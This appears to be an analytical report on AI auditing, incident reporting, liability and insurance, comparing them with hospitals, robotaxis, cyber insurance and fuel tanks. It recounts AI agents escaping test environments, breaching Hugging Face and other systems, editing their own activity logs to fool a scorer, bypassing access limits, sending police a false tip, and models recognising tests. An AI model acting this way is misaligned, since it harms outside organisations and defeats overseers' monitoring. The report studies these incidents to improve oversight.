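The recommendations would also expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The legislature would have to turn most of these proposals into law. They go well beyond SB 53, which requires no independent audits. However, California has already enacted some supporting legislation. SB 813 covers verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

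The governor's office says the proposals follow dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. So even this plan to test before harm occurs came after something had gone wrong. The incidents also show that a test can be dangerous if the testers don't contain the model properly.

### What a test can miss

Pollution is easier to measure than AI safety. In Gujarat, a second agency could return to the same pipe, test for the same chemicals and compare the numbers. AI evaluators often use different methods, so their results are hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also points out that repeating a test may require the model's weights. To allow spot checks, a developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version the auditor tested.

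Repeating a test shows whether the auditor reported the result honestly, but not whether the test was any good. If the pharmacy agent behaves carefully because it recognises the auditor's made-up patients, a second team that repeats the test will get the same falsely reassuring result. Unannounced inspections help with a factory because its managers don't know when to run the plant cleanly, but they help less with a model that can recognise a test from its contents.

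Evaluators can also test the wrong thing. An AI agent is a model plus the software around it, and Solaiman notes that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore misjudge the agent. Testing the whole agent is expensive, though, and customers keep changing how they use it.

Supporters of testing can reply that spot checks don't have to stop at release. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep assessments, a new review after any major change or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. An auditor could also take a random sample of what the system did for real customers, which avoids the problem of staged tests.

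Suppose an auditor examines 500 of the refund agent's conversations every week, and the two-parcel fault affects 1 in 200. The chance that the first week's sample includes at least one faulty refund is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If the auditor checks the refunds against the warehouse records, the retailer could learn of the fault within days instead of in January.

Rarer faults are much harder to catch this way. If a fault affects 1 conversation in 100,000, the same sample has about a 0.5% chance of including it in any week, and 23% over a year. That might be tolerable for refunds, but not if the model is helping someone build a weapon. In those cases the auditor has to know which warning signs to search the records for, and needs permission to read customers' conversations.

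## Do harmful events reach the record?

Incident reports, lawsuits and insurance claims can correct an audit only if somebody notices that something went wrong and records it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by one leading developer broke into another company, and the developer was among the last to learn of it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including an unreleased one. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

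*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes its dates for the attack from OpenAI's own investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI later conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a quicker response.

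Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with logs of more than 17,000 events from the attack and a security team able to analyse them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis. A dental practice with no security staff might never have noticed an intruder.

### Why California did not require a report

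Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Under the law's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, loss of control of a model counts only if it ends up "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. The clause on stolen weights also requires an injury, and the damage fell far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe.

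The clause on deceiving the developer comes closest to covering the breach, because it requires no injury. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, and they found that the agents had tampered with records of their own activity. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer. The breach would have been reportable under this clause only if the state had decided that fooling a scorer counts as getting round the developer's controls, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Neither question would have mattered if the law did not require an injury for loss of control.

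*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no escape by AI agents so far has clearly met this definition, which New York and Illinois have largely copied. After the breach, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company. The subpoena gave California a way to demand the facts, but only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

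OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office of the breach, although it is unclear whether it had to. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must cause certain kinds of harm, which the breach arguably did not. European Commission guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

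Beyond the near-miss reports and safe harbours described earlier, GovAI wants reporting rules to cover what models do during training, testing and internal use, which is where the breach started. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something, since Hugging Face went five days without knowing.

### Incidents found months later

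Other developers searched their own records for similar events. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and disclosed them on 30 July.

The search had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

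Less serious events turned up in late September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

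The model that was supposed to fill in a practice visa form belongs to the second group. It submitted 20 incomplete applications to the live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the police criticised how long Anthropic took to detect and report it. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

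The delays look like this:

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8–9 October |
| False tip to police | July | Late September | Early October |

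Reporting deadlines do little to shorten most of this delay, because a 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns of an event. Anthropic took months to learn of the January incident, then disclosed it within weeks.

Some of the delay came after discovery, though. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

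The public record may include only a small share of AI incidents. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Auditors could still learn from this material, but very little of it is public.

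Developers may not see incidents involving their open-weight models, because anyone can run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't watch them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reporting duties to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build and operate agents.

### Checking hospital reports against patients' records

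Nobody knows what share of AI incidents goes unrecorded, because nobody has a full list to compare the records with. Hospitals have something close to a full list of harm to patients, because doctors can read patients' files for signs of it.

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services asked hospitals whether their incident systems had recorded known cases in which medical care harmed a patient. Doctors had identified these cases by reviewing the files of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Every hospital had an incident system, but together the systems had captured only about 14% of the events.

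According to hospital administrators, staff did not think they were supposed to report about 62% of the events, often because they regarded them as ordinary complications. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Fear of blame was therefore not the obvious reason that events went unreported.

Staff reported 40 of the harmful events in the sample. Hospitals investigated 28 of those, and five led to a change of policy. Those five are fewer than 2 in every 100 of all the harmful events in the sample. The true share is probably lower still, because the doctors who read the files must have missed some harm that nobody wrote down.

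The organisations that accredit American hospitals didn't catch the gap. They told the inspector general that they paid more attention to how hospitals used information than to how hospitals collected it. A hospital could pass with a well-run committee that reviewed only one-seventh of its accidents. The inspector general's office repeated its review for a later group of patients and reported in 2025 that hospitals had still missed about half of the harm.

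The pharmacy agent described earlier would have the same problem. If it orders a dose slightly too large and the patient feels dizzy, the nurse may attribute the dizziness to the illness. A duty to report will not help until someone tells nurses which symptoms to look for and asks them to check the order.

### What reports about medical AI leave out

Makers of medical devices have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. For devices in general, the record has been very incomplete. In 1986 Congress's investigators at the General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by making hospitals report too.

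Nobody has done a similar count for devices that use AI. Researchers have studied what existing reports contain, though this can't show how many are missing. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. In 82% of cases, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, rather than the algorithm. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss most of these cases.

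Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined whether AI had anything to do with the problems described in 429 reports about AI devices. It possibly did in 108 reports (25%), and another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. So even when an event reaches the record, an auditor may not be able to learn anything about the AI from it.

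### Crash reports and Cruise

Records of self-driving car crashes are much better. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A robotaxi company can hardly miss a crash, because its cars carry cameras and are monitored remotely by staff.

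The first results also showed that the count depends on how companies learn about crashes. Between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for the number of cars or the miles they drove, so they couldn't show which company's system was safer.

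A robotaxi company that reports every scraped bumper will look worse than it should when compared with police figures for human drivers, because those figures miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that police are not told about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and about 32% of those that injure someone.

An incomplete report can be as damaging as a missing one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging.

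The omitted part was what engineers most needed to know. Another driver had caused the first impact, and a careful human might not have avoided the second. But the robotaxi had failed to detect that a person was underneath it and had then made things worse, a fault other developers could test for. An auditor who checked only whether Cruise had filed a report would have missed the omission.

The truth came out because Cruise's own cameras had recorded the event and regulators eventually saw the full video. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. The suspension mattered far more than the fines to a company that had spent billions of dollars on development.

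Robotaxis show that mandatory reporting can produce a good record when crashes are visible, the definition of a reportable event is simple, and a second source can contradict the company. Few uses of AI agents meet all three conditions. For example, the refund agent that overpaid 1,400 customers caused no visible event like a crash, and no camera recorded its error.

### What public incident databases count

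Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, and people often cite their totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AIAAIC Repository also covers events that could cause harm, but only if they have become public. AIAAIC accepts submissions, as does the AI Incident Database, which ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

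All three therefore count events that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing or submitting. Journalists have more reason to write about famous companies, unusual failures and identifiable victims than about a shoe retailer's bookkeeping. A flaw that costs 10,000 people $8 each may do more damage than a chatbot that insults one celebrity, but the insult is more likely to be recorded.

Attention also changes over time. After the Hugging Face breach, developers searched their archives and reporters started asking questions. A database will show more incidents for the summer and autumn of 2026 partly because more people were looking. Some of those incidents were months old when people found them.

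Even a complete record would need a rule for what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, along with how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR and Redwood Research. A database could reasonably count that as one incident, as one for each organisation the agents attacked, or as 700.

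The entries also contain little that would help an engineer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the databases depend on voluntary and mostly public information, so they usually lack an agent's reasoning or browsing history. A reader may learn that an agent deleted a customer's files but not whether it misread the request, followed an instruction hidden in a web page, or used a tool that malfunctioned. These faults need different fixes and different audit tests.

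### Dividing incidents by use

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million. If use of other AI systems grew at a similar rate, recorded incidents per user fell by about half. The count alone can't show whether AI became riskier or safer to use. Adjusting it for ChatGPT's growth isn't reliable either, because the database also includes deepfakes, robotaxis and much else that has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

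Trout and colleagues approach this problem for frontier AI with a ratio of incidents to usage. They build an index of each and compare how the two change over time, much as dividing the pharmacy agent's reports by its orders showed whether it had become safer.

Each index combines several sources, any of which could be misleading, so the report recalculates the ratio with one source left out, and then with two, to see whether the trend depends on any of them. It also discusses biases in both indexes. The measure of usage matters a good deal. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to the same report, so if incidents had tripled, the number per dollar would have fallen. But a dollar buys a different amount of AI each year, and an agent that runs for eight hours can do more damage than a chatbot that answers one question.

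A ratio of this kind corrects for growth in use, but it can't correct for incidents that nobody records:

recorded incidents per use = actual incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose one developer's agents fail twice in every 10,000 tasks, and the developer monitors them well enough to record half of the failures, or 1 per 10,000 tasks. A careless competitor's agents fail six times in every 10,000 tasks, but the competitor records only a tenth of the failures, or 0.6 per 10,000. The competitor's agents fail three times as often but appear 40% safer. An insurer using these figures would charge the careful developer more, and an auditor using them would spend more time there.

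Controlled tests avoid part of this difficulty because the testers know how many times they ran the system and can read every transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the institute had switched on internet access and ran the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens with ordinary customers. An insurer needs a reliable count under normal conditions, which so far only companies can collect.

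### Lawyers and the missing breach reports

A company that investigates its own failure may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. If fear of such lawsuits keeps companies from investigating properly, liability would damage the record that insurers and auditors need.

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In the United States, confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice are privileged, so an opponent in court can't demand to see them. Similar protection covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. When hackers steal a company's data, its lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves so that these protections cover the findings.

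For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and the security researcher Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people about this practice, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. Lawyers commonly told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited their direct contact with the client, and preferred investigation firms that did not already know the client's systems. They also restricted who inside the company could read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing another breach could know less than the lawyers about what had happened.

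A 2020 ruling helps explain the caution. Customers suing the bank Capital One over a data breach asked for the report by Mandiant, the firm that investigated it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. The judge ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same one without a lawsuit. Sharing the findings widely, as a safety engineer would want, had weakened the bank's claim to keep them private.

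Interviews can show that lawyers do this and why, but not how many later breaches it caused. In hospitals, staff did not recognise most unreported harm as reportable, which suggests that fear of legal consequences is only part of the problem. Lawsuits also bring out facts, such as those in the Mandiant report, which customers would never have seen if nobody had sued.

Leading AI developers were fairly open in 2026. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face breach and gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But the two groups studied only the period from 7 to 13 July, though the activity leading up to the breach began in May. OpenAI's account also omitted the instructions it had given the agents. Legal caution might explain these gaps, but so might trade secrets or a wish to publish quickly, and outsiders can't tell which.

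These disclosures are also weak evidence that developers would stay candid under stricter liability, because they were risking relatively little. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally broke into a computer, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. Most of the reported attacks also exposed no personal data. If developers had to pay for any harm their agents caused, as Weil proposes, their lawyers would have much more reason to step in before anyone wrote anything down. Matias and Zhang think New York's new law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest rules.

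### Protecting the report and keeping the logs

The 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure uses the compromise described earlier, which keeps a company's report out of court but not the facts behind it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods would go further by protecting an investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it, and in return requiring the company to disclose specific technical findings. Companies would no longer have to withhold information from their own engineers to keep a document out of court.

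Protection of this kind works only if records of the underlying facts still exist. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for routinely deleting logs before anyone knows of a problem. The shoe retailer that deletes its chat logs after thirty days would have lost its records of the first mistaken refunds long before its bookkeeper noticed the gap in January.

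A duty to keep logs would fix this if it lasted long enough. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those rules would not cover Anthropic's internal tests, but the January incident shows that six months can be too short. It came to light in August, when a company that deleted its transcripts after exactly six months would no longer have had the ones from the incident.

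Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include what the user asked, what the agent did and any reasoning it wrote down. With this evidence, the pharmacy developer could establish whether its agent ordered a drug twice because it misunderstood the hospital's request or because the connection dropped and the software resent the order.

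The agents that attacked Hugging Face edited records of what they had done, so developers also need logs that the agents can't change. Hoefer notes that the federal practices published in October include tamper-resistant logs. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning may have an incentive to mislead the people investigating them, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. An agent's written reasoning is still useful evidence, but investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

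Keeping logs for a long time puts users' privacy at risk, because their conversations make up much of the log. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that can identify people even after a company has removed their names. A hospital's records of its pharmacy agent would contain diagnoses and prescriptions. Storing them for years so that an investigator can trace a rare fault also gives thieves more time to steal them.

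## Do premiums reward safer systems or better paperwork?

When an AI system's failure does get recorded, an insurer may have to pay a claim. That claim can improve other systems only if insurers then charge more to cover those likely to fail in the same way. A developer will put its effort into filling in forms well if that lowers its premium as much as making its system safer would.

Insurers have sold little AI cover, so most of the evidence comes from older kinds of insurance. The closest is cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches.

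### Cyber insurance and the questionnaire

A company that wants cyber cover usually answers a long questionnaire about its security. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that these forms often miss how the company has set up its safeguards. For example, many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. A company might require it for staff logging in from home but not for administrators logging in to the servers, and still truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication. Since insurers couldn't tell well-defended customers from badly defended ones, they mostly set premiums by revenue or industry.

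Suppose two retailers have the same revenue, and hackers could cost either $50 million. The careful retailer has a 1% chance of such a loss each year and the careless one a 3% chance. Their expected losses are $500,000 and $1.5 million a year, but the insurer charges both $1 million a year. The careful retailer overpays by $500,000, and the careless one underpays by the same amount.

The careless retailer could cut its risk to 1% by spending $600,000 a year on security. That would reduce expected claims by $1 million, but the insurer would keep the whole saving because the premium wouldn't change. The retailer's insurance therefore gives it no reason to spend the money, though it has other reasons to avoid hackers, such as protecting its reputation.

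Now suppose the insurer takes 25% off the premium for any customer that says it uses multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to that size for excellent security. The careless retailer could spend $50,000 to switch it on for a few accounts, answer yes, and save $250,000. Doing the job properly would cost $600,000 and earn the same discount, so the retailer protects only a few accounts.

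Insurers also failed to foresee the biggest change in the risk, the rise of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. Claims for these attacks jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Sezaneh Seymour of the cyber insurer Coalition and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh gave American insurance regulators a presentation on the aftermath, which is included in NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024). They quoted one insurer that had rebuilt its ransomware model after the losses and admitted that "it was from my understanding and not from real data".

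### After the ransomware losses

The losses made insurers stricter. The insurance broker Marsh identified 12 security controls, and insurers were more likely to turn down a company that lacked any of them. Riedenstein credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Software companies and regulators were also promoting it, so it is hard to say how much of the change insurers caused. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier if competition for customers had not weakened their bargaining position.

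Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* tests whether the answers on a questionnaire predict claims. Its analysts matched companies' answers with their claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, they divided the claim rate of companies that answered no by the rate of those that answered yes. A result above 1 means companies that reported having the safeguard had a lower claim rate.

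Three of the questions concerned multi-factor authentication (MFA). The ratio was 1.25 for using it on remote logins, 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Individually, these answers were of little use to an insurer, but companies that answered yes to all three were 1.4 times less likely to have a claim than those without these protections. Scott Stransky, who runs Marsh McLennan's cyber risk centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies install MFA in some places "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA".

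The strongest predictor of a claim was whether a company used software that automatically enforces secure settings across its systems. Companies without it were 5.58 times as likely to have one, but 96% of companies said they had the software. If both figures describe the same companies, the 4% that said no accounted for about 19% of claims. The other 81% came from companies that said yes, and this question could not help the insurer tell those companies apart.

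Since the ransomware losses, more insurers have also scanned customers' systems from the internet, which shows some of what a company is actually running. Seymour and Woods reviewed studies that compared scans with claims. In Coalition's data, companies with an unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim. Those that left a common remote-control tool open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely, and those that exposed one brand of security device were 4.7 times as likely.

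Seymour's employer sells insurance based on such scans, but the presentation describes their weaknesses. A scan covers only the outside of a network. A company that repairs flaws quickly may also be careful in ways the scan misses, so the repairs may not explain all the difference. Seymour and Woods point out that a correlation is enough for an insurer that only wants to set the right price. An insurer that offers a discount for a particular change also needs to know that the change itself prevents losses.

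Some rewards are also too small to matter. In 2019 Coalition offered to halve the deductible, by up to $10,000, for customers that lost money through business email despite requiring multi-factor authentication on it (Insurance Journal, 2019). If one customer in a hundred has such a loss each year, the offer is worth at most $100 a year to the average customer.

Trout and colleagues read the record more optimistically, based on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios have averaged 29%. The gap between these insurers and the quarter with the highest loss ratios grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone can't explain differences this large, so careful selection of customers, required safeguards and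 advice must also have helped.

But an insurer that turns away risky customers will have fewer claims even if nobody's security improves. The rejected companies may buy cover elsewhere or go without. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, which is stronger evidence. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with.

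If insurers reimburse ransoms, criminals also have more reason to attack insured companies, and better security at each company might not make up for the extra attacks.

Cyber insurers have become better at spotting certain kinds of carelessness, mainly by inspecting systems instead of asking companies about them. Newer research also measures how widely a company uses a safeguard. TechIntelPro reports that in Marsh McLennan's 2025 study, each 25% increase in the coverage of software that watches for attacks on individual computers went with a 10% lower chance of a breach. Knowing how widely a company uses a safeguard is more useful to an underwriter than knowing only whether it does, but the finding doesn't prove that lower premiums persuaded anyone to buy the software.

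### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Better evidence that premiums can prevent accidents comes from filling stations. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old bare steel, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

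By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used this difference in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* to study whether private premiums prevented leaks.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. At one large insurer, the basic annual premium in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600–3,000 more to buy, but over 30 years it saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value. One of three insurers refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

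Leaks fell in all three states, partly because new federal standards were coming into force, but they fell most in Michigan:

| State | Sites with a leak, per 100 a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 leaks prevented over eight years and about $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

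Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites instead of 2.56. On that more cautious comparison, the change prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a large effect.

Michigan's stations did not close at a higher rate than those in Illinois, so closures alone can't explain the result. Yin and colleagues think that insurance gave owners a reason to close or replace the leakiest tanks early. The number of active sites in Illinois dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the federal deadline, which suggests that many owners there had waited for it. Michigan had no such drop.

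Owners with private insurance might also have hidden their leaks, since a reported leak raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues could not measure this directly, but they give reasons to doubt it. Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30–40% of sites every year. Owners had to test the ground when they removed a tank, and buyers usually tested a site before purchase. The fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel an owner's cover for concealing one.

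The risk was unusually easy for insurers to price. Corrosion caused most serious leaks, and insurers could judge much of the danger from a tank's age and construction before it leaked. Age and construction could change a premium tenfold, while a previous leak raised it by only 10–20%. Leaks were also common enough for insurers to tell whether their prices were sensible.

AI may have an equivalent of the double-walled tank. Some defences against prompt injection try to recognise hidden instructions, but an inventive attacker may get round them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, keep outside text from controlling what the agent does. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to charge less for systems with this stronger kind of defence, which an inspector can confirm from the design, like a tank's second wall.

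The Michigan study compares risk-based premiums with a flat fee. It does not compare insured companies with uninsured ones, so it can't show whether insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard, which is the question in Trout's model. An uninsured owner who could afford the clean-up might have replaced the old tank even sooner.

### Monitored drivers and injured workers

The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman conducted the study of monitored drivers that Trout cites. They measured the 30% improvement during a limited period when a large American car insurer recorded people's driving.

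An AI insurer would want an improvement like this. The drivers' insurer measured what they did rather than relying on their descriptions of themselves. But drivers improved because they knew someone was watching, so the insurer has to keep watching for the improvement to last. Volunteers also don't represent everyone else. A developer with embarrassing records would be the least likely to share them for a discount.

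In workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, insurers charge large employers partly according to their own past claims, using a version of the formula described earlier. An employer can therefore lower its premium by preventing injuries or by preventing claims for injuries that do occur.

Suppose a back injury at a warehouse would add $25,000 to the employer's premiums over the next few years. The employer could avoid that by buying a $15,000 lifting machine to prevent the injury. It could also have a supervisor suggest that the injured worker take sick leave instead of filing a claim, which costs almost nothing. In both cases, the insurer would record no claim.

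Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed companies in Quebec and found that employers responded to this kind of pricing by doing more for safety and also by managing claims more aggressively. To reduce the temptation to hide small injuries, most American states count only 30% of the cost of a claim that involves medical treatment but no lost wages when they calculate an employer's premium.

Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, so they are a better test of whether work became safer. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in the 1980s that without workers' compensation, the death rate in American workplaces would have been at least a fifth higher. This suggests that charging employers for injuries improves safety, even if it also makes injury records less reliable.

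AI developers would have the same choice. An insurer that raises premiums after every reported failure gives a developer a reason to test its agent more thoroughly, but also to settle quietly with the customer. A retailer whose agent overpaid 1,400 refunds might accept a credit against next year's fees, and the insurer would never hear about it.

### Insurers who teach customers to avoid lawsuits

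An insurer, too, can save money without making anyone safer. The sociologist and lawyer Shauhin Talesh studied employment practices insurance, which pays when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or unfair dismissal. The insurers give employers training, telephone advice and model handbooks. Talesh found that they tended to treat compliance with discrimination law as a way to avoid lawsuits and gave much less attention to whether employers treated workers fairly.

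This advice can be useful. An employer that trains managers not to harass staff will probably have fewer victims as well as fewer lawsuits. But some of the advice helps only the employer. A manager who learns to document every reason for a dismissal will be harder to sue, whether or not the dismissal was fair.

An insurer of the pharmacy agent could similarly tell the developer to keep signed risk assessments, have hospitals accept responsibility for checking every order, and send all complaints to a lawyer. Fewer patients would win compensation, so the insurer would pay less, but the agent would order as many wrong doses as before.

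The insurance law scholar Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that scholars had exaggerated how well insurers regulate their customers. They doubt that most insurers have the ability or incentive to do much. Inspection and research cost money, and an insurer can make a good profit from a dangerous activity if it charges enough.

The fuel-tank evidence does not refute this view, because the tank insurers didn't have to invent anything. Safer tanks were already on sale, and federal rules required owners to buy insurance and have some way to detect leaks. The insurers set prices that made the safer tanks cheaper to own. AI insurers can't yet rely on as much existing technology and regulation.

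### AI exclusions

Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI but whose general wording happens to cover it. Insurers call this "silent coverage". The insurer may not know that the customer uses AI, in which case it can't charge a careless user more than a careful one.

A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI when they sell cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

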